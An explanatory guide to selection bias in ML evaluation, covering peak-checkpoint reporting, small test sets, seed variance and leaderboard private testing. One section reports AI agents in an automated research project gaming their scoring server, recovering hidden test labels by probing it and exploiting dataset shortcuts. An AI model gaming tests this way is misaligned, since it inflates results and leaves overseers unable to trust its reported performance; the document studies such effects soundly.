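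Choosing a checkpoint on the development set is good practice if the reported score comes from the server with the hidden answers. The bias arises when the paper reports the development score itself, and its size depends on the benchmark. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. RTE has only 277 development questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 raises the expected score by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.8 on RTE. A developer used to ImageNet may therefore see no harm in the practice until they work with a small test set.

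Fregonara and colleagues suspect that researchers accept such scores because training is expensive and everyone else's scores have the same flaw. Some evidence supports this attitude. When other researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell considerably, mainly because the new images were somewhat different, but the models kept roughly the same order. This attitude is not justified when only one competitor tunes on the test set. In a study of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, a single model deliberately tuned this way reached the top ranks.

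### Peaks on 36 questions

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, is unusually frank about a peak that shrank. The section on theory gave this guide's error margins for 36 and 500 questions. Verma used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and chose checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per dataset.

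| Dataset | Peak on about 36 questions (%) | Same model on 500 questions (%) | Published 7-billion-parameter result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.7 | 55.6 | 65.6 |
| Natural Questions | 41.7 | 35.0 | 41.2 |

On 500 questions, the model scored 6 to 10 points below published models nearly twice its size, although it appeared to match them on the small sets.

Luck could explain both drops. A score on 36 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, even without checkpoint selection. Choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints would raise the reported score by 5 to 6 points on average if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

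The larger test also changed the order of neighbouring checkpoints, but the best of the five versions of the training method remained the best. This is plausible because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, while the versions differed a good deal. In earlier versions, the model had stopped exploring new answers or had become too random. A small test can therefore detect a failed method even if it can't show whether step 700 or step 750 is better.

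Verma now recommends at least 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint and 1,000 for measuring small differences, reasoning that the margin of ±4.4 points at 500 questions is enough to separate two checkpoints 5 points apart. This is true only because both checkpoints answer the same questions. The margin for the difference between them would be ±6.2 points if their errors were independent, but it is ±2.8 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

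Two evaluations of the best version gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, even though each used 500 questions per dataset. Chance cannot plausibly produce a gap that large. Verma lists several possible causes, including the description of the search tool in the prompt, the program that extracts the answer and the state of the search index. Verma treats the average as unresolved and bases no performance claim on it.

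### Agents with unlimited scoring

An automated search can exploit a test set far more thoroughly than a person choosing among ten checkpoints. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed methods, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). The models were trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion.

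Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents were not given the test labels, but they could request a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also recovered labels from the server by changing the prediction for one question and checking whether the score rose. With exact scores, n + 1 submissions would be enough to recover all n answers. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten for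 hundreds of hours of work.

If the developer in the invented run tried 20 seeds, with ten checkpoints per run, there would be 200 candidates. If all were equally good on hard questions and every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best score would be 5.8 points too high on average, compared with 3.2 for a single run.

Still, luck on the chat questions cannot explain all of the agents' success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The researchers allowed new settings for each dataset but did not allow changes to the methods. These scores may therefore also be slightly too high,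 but they are better evidence than the 0.97.

A test on Anthropic's own training system was less successful. One of the agents' methods improved a chat model based on Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. If the full report is right, the method behind the 0.97 has not been tested in production. Wen and colleagues think they may have read the large model's preferences too crudely, so the failure may be due more to their set-up than to the method.

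The agents also found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor. In the coding data, some agents ran the programs. Agents also grouped programs by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

Both datasets had an additional out-of-distribution test. The coding test was a hard set in the sense used here, because its problems were medium-hard to very hard and the training problems were easy to medium. Methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on these tests. A hard set exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on hard questions, and there is no reason why running a program should fail on them. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They did so by inspecting the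 methods, which a reader with only two accuracy figures cannot do.

### Publishing the best of several models

Companies can make a similar selection among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

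Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with 50 identical versions that receive 3,000 votes each, which gives each score a standard error of 6.34 points on the site's scale. They multiply this by √(2 ln 50) and conclude that the highest-scoring version would score 17.7 points too high. However, that multiplier is the upper bound from the section on theory, and the exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14.3 points. For 27 identical versions, the result would be 12.7 points.

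They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is unsurprising, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving the model.

In practice, private versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues calculate that if the true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 versions would lead the average by about 56 points, and they count the whole lead as bias. The exact multiplier gives a lead of 47 points, of which about 43 are a real advantage of the chosen version and only 4 are luck, because the real differences are much larger than the noise. Users would benefit from the 43 points if the company releases the version it tested and votes on the site reflect what users need.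 The comparison is still unfair to a rival that could enter only one version.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. With three identical versions, the expected lift would be 5.4 points. For a training run, publishing every score would mean printing the whole accuracy curve.

### How much scores vary without any selection

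Randomness in sampling answers can by itself change a score by several points. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, each with eight answers per question. The model's average accuracy ranged from 42.9 to 47.5% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 20.4 to 27.1% on another mathematics competition, HMMT 2025. Averaged over four competitions, it ranged only from 34.0 to 35.3%. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), 16 such evaluations of one model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points.

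With 32 answers per question, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.2 points on the same 30 questions. Theory predicts about as much. If q is again the probability that the model gets a particular question right, the standard deviation between evaluations with k answers to each of n questions is

√(average of q(1 − q) / (nk)).

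With n = 30 and an average q(1 − q) of 0.1, this is 2.0 points for eight answers and 1.0 for 32.

However, sampling more answers per question doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few questions. In the same example, even with unlimited answers to the 30 questions, a measured accuracy of 45% would have a standard error of about 7 points as an estimate of the model's accuracy on competition problems in general. A paper that reports "45 ± 1" may therefore be precise about one year's competition but greatly understate the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on competition mathematics as a whole.

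Training a model again with a new seed can change its score much more than evaluating the same model again. Deshmukh and colleagues trained three models on mathematics by projected distillation, changing only the seed, and the models scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8% on 500 problems. Evaluating one of these models again typically changed its score by only 0.6 points. The mean of the three scores is 58.3%, with a standard error of about 14 points, but a paper that reported the best seed would give 74.9%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed of a 35-billion-parameter model affected its scores more than any change to the data or training recipe. The share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41%.

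Some methods are more stable. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three runs of its method. Because variation differs between methods, researchers have to measure it for their own method and cannot use another paper's error margin.

Much of the published progress on small tests may be within these margins. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated recent 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models under the same conditions on AIME 2024. Many scored substantially lower than their original papers reported, and the improvements from recent methods fell entirely within the range of scores that their common starting model produced. The paper also found that prompt wording, sampling settings, and even hardware and software could change results.

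*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, with 32 answers per question. It estimates that the seed and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by 3 to 5 points.

| Model | Test | Published score (%) | Standardised score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
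| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

*A selection from the comparison by Tu and colleagues. AMC is another American mathematics competition.*

The table shows how much a score depends on the test conditions, and selection bias may be one part of that. Tu and colleagues point out that the original papers used different prompts, sampling settings and numbers of attempts. Open-RS3's fall of nearly 16 points looks like a lucky peak, since 46.7% is 14 right answers out of 30. But selection would push published scores up, so it would not explain why the last two models did better when Tu and colleagues retested them.

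### Five ways to report the invented run

The developer of the invented run has several alternatives to reporting peak accuracy. The table compares them on the 100 hard questions, where the base model scored 30%.

| Rule | Hard accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Answers to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 38 | 8 | 1,000 | Too high on average, and needs hard labels |
| Final checkpoint | 32 | 2 | 100 | Depends on the training length |
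| Mean of the last three | 32 | 2 | 300 | Describes no single model |
| Best checkpoint on easy questions | 31 | 1 | 10,100 | Easy and hard accuracy may peak at different times |
| Whole curve, five seeds | A mean and interval at each step | A mean and interval at each step | 5,000 | Needs four more training runs |

*The number of answers assumes one per question and leaves out the base model.*

Evaluating only the final checkpoint takes the least compute, and its score has no selection bias if the developer fixed the training length beforehand. But a developer can also look at the curve, decide that training should have stopped at checkpoint 4, and report a "final" accuracy of 38%. The term is therefore informative only if the paper says when and how the researchers set the training length. The final score is also a poor summary of a method whose accuracy collapses late in training, as it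 did in some of the runs described earlier.

Averaging the scores of the last three checkpoints (31, 33 and 32%) makes the result depend less on any one of them. Assuming a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the standard error of the gain from 3.0 points to 2.4 at best. The improvement is small because all three checkpoints answer the same 100 questions and the base model's score has its own error. The average is also not the score of a single model that the developer could release. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does produce such a model, but its accuracy may be higher or lower than theirs, so the developer has to test it separately.

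Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on easy questions is fair to a user who has labels only for those questions. In the invented run, the checkpoint chosen this way scores 1 point lower on the hard set than the final checkpoint. That difference is a single question, so it is not an argument against the rule. The rule requires ten tests on 1,000 easy questions, but most developers already run those tests to monitor training.

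*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports scores for both the final model and the one selected by a proxy score. AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model in five subjects, with three seeds each. When the agent was Claude Code, the selected model scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final one in every subject. When it was Codex, the two had identical scores. Reporting both also makes a failure easier to see. With Claude Code, accuracy in mathematics fell from 65.3% before the agent started to 61.0% for the selected model and 58.7% for the final one.

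The final mathematics score has a standard deviation of 5.6 points across seeds. Readers may take "58.7 ± 5.6" for a 95% interval, but with only three seeds that interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, or about ±14 points. Papers should say whether the number after the ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

Reporting the whole accuracy curve across several seeds is the most informative option. Ren and colleagues repeated their main fine-tuning run with three seeds and published the mean and standard deviation at each tested step.

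| Step | Programming (%) | Graduate-level science (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 38.0 ± 0.4 | 42.1 ± 1.0 | 59.4 ± 2.6 |
| 20 | 15.5 ± 0.6 | 29.3 ± 0.9 | 35.6 ± 0.5 |
| 40 | 38.6 ± 1.3 | 40.3 ± 1.2 | 45.4 ± 2.2 |
| 80 | 42.0 ± 1.1 | 46.1 ± 2.5 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| 160 | 48.2 ± 0.4 | 51.7 ± 0.9 | 61.7 ± 1.6 |

*Part of the training curve from Ren and colleagues, with standard deviations over three seeds.*

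The fall at step 20 and the recovery afterwards are much larger than the variation between seeds, so they come from the method rather than from chance differences between runs. The last column shows that the model followed instructions best before training began and had nearly recovered by step 160. A paper that reported only the highest score in each column, including the base model's, would show no loss.

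For the invented run, five seeds would reduce the standard error of the final gain only from 3.0 points to 2.3, assuming the trained models' own errors are independent between runs. The base model is the same in all five comparisons, so its error does not average out, and any real differences between seeds would add to the uncertainty. A 2-point gain would still be indistinguishable from none. With 900 hard questions as well as five seeds, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing. A developer who has to choose between more seeds and more hard questions should therefore look for more questions first, unless the method is as unstable as the one that scored 31% with one seed and 75% with another.

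### Matching the figure to the claim

Researchers can legitimately use the peak when they are studying whether training on easy questions can produce a good model for hard ones at all. The developer of the invented run could report that checkpoint 4 scored 38% and was the best of ten, then test it on new hard questions. If it scores 36% on those, the developer can claim that the run produced a model with about that accuracy. Without new questions, the 38% is a reason for further work and should not appear in the abstract as the method's result.

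The relevant score for someone who wants to use the method is the one they could reproduce with the labels they have. If they have some labelled hard questions, they can use those to choose a checkpoint, so the paper should do the same and report accuracy on other hard questions. A user with only easy questions would get 31 or 32% in the invented run. If a score relies on labels the user would not have, it should go in a separate column marked as oracle selection.

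The most useful figure for comparing two methods under equal conditions is the average difference between them over several seeds, with an interval. Fregonara and colleagues use, alongside accuracy, the share of repeated runs in which one method beats the other, counting ties as half. A share of 0.5 means that neither has an advantage. A developer who can do only one run can use this share to estimate how likely the better method is to come out ahead.

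A comparison under equal conditions gives both models the same number of attempts per question. Tu and colleagues found that papers often allow the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few, so part of the reported gain comes from the extra attempts. They propose a minimum standard for reinforcement learning that includes a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, and results from at least three seeds with an interval or standard deviation. They acknowledge that this would make evaluation more expensive.

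Claims about easy-to-hard generalisation need both scores from the same checkpoint. A fair summary of the invented run would be that easy accuracy rose from 70% to 82% and hard accuracy from 30% to 32%, with a margin of about 6 points on the hard gain. The next sentence could give the peak hard accuracy of 38%, its step number, and the easy accuracy of 80% at that step.

### What a reader needs to judge a published peak

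A reader who knows only that hard accuracy rose "from 30 to 38%" cannot tell whether the gain is real. The following details would help, and most of them take a line or two:

- the number of questions in each test set, and the number of answers per question;
- the number of checkpoints, seeds and settings from which the researchers chose the best;
- whether they chose it on the same questions that they used for the reported score;
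- the final accuracy, and when they fixed the training length;
- the base model's accuracy with the same prompt, answer limit and number of attempts;
- the easy and hard accuracy of one and the same checkpoint.

The first two are enough for a rough estimate of the bias. For 100 questions and ten checkpoints, the bias is about 3 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and about 7 if they are independent. Subtracting it from an 8-point gain leaves about 5 points in the first case and 1 in the second. With 1,000 questions, most of the gain would remain in both cases.

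The base model's score deserves particular attention because an error in it changes the gain as much as an error in the peak does. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model accuracies reported in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results and found possible discrepancies. They also point out that a gain from learning the answer format would not reflect the new reasoning ability researchers hope for.

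Old test questions are another reason for caution. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a problem and let them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of these incomplete problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems, but none from AIME 2025. The model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. Peak accuracy on such a set may therefore reflect memory even if it is free of selection bias.

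Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their checkpoints and the model's output for every test question. If researchers did this for every checkpoint of a run, readers could estimate the correlation between checkpoints and run the split-half test themselves.
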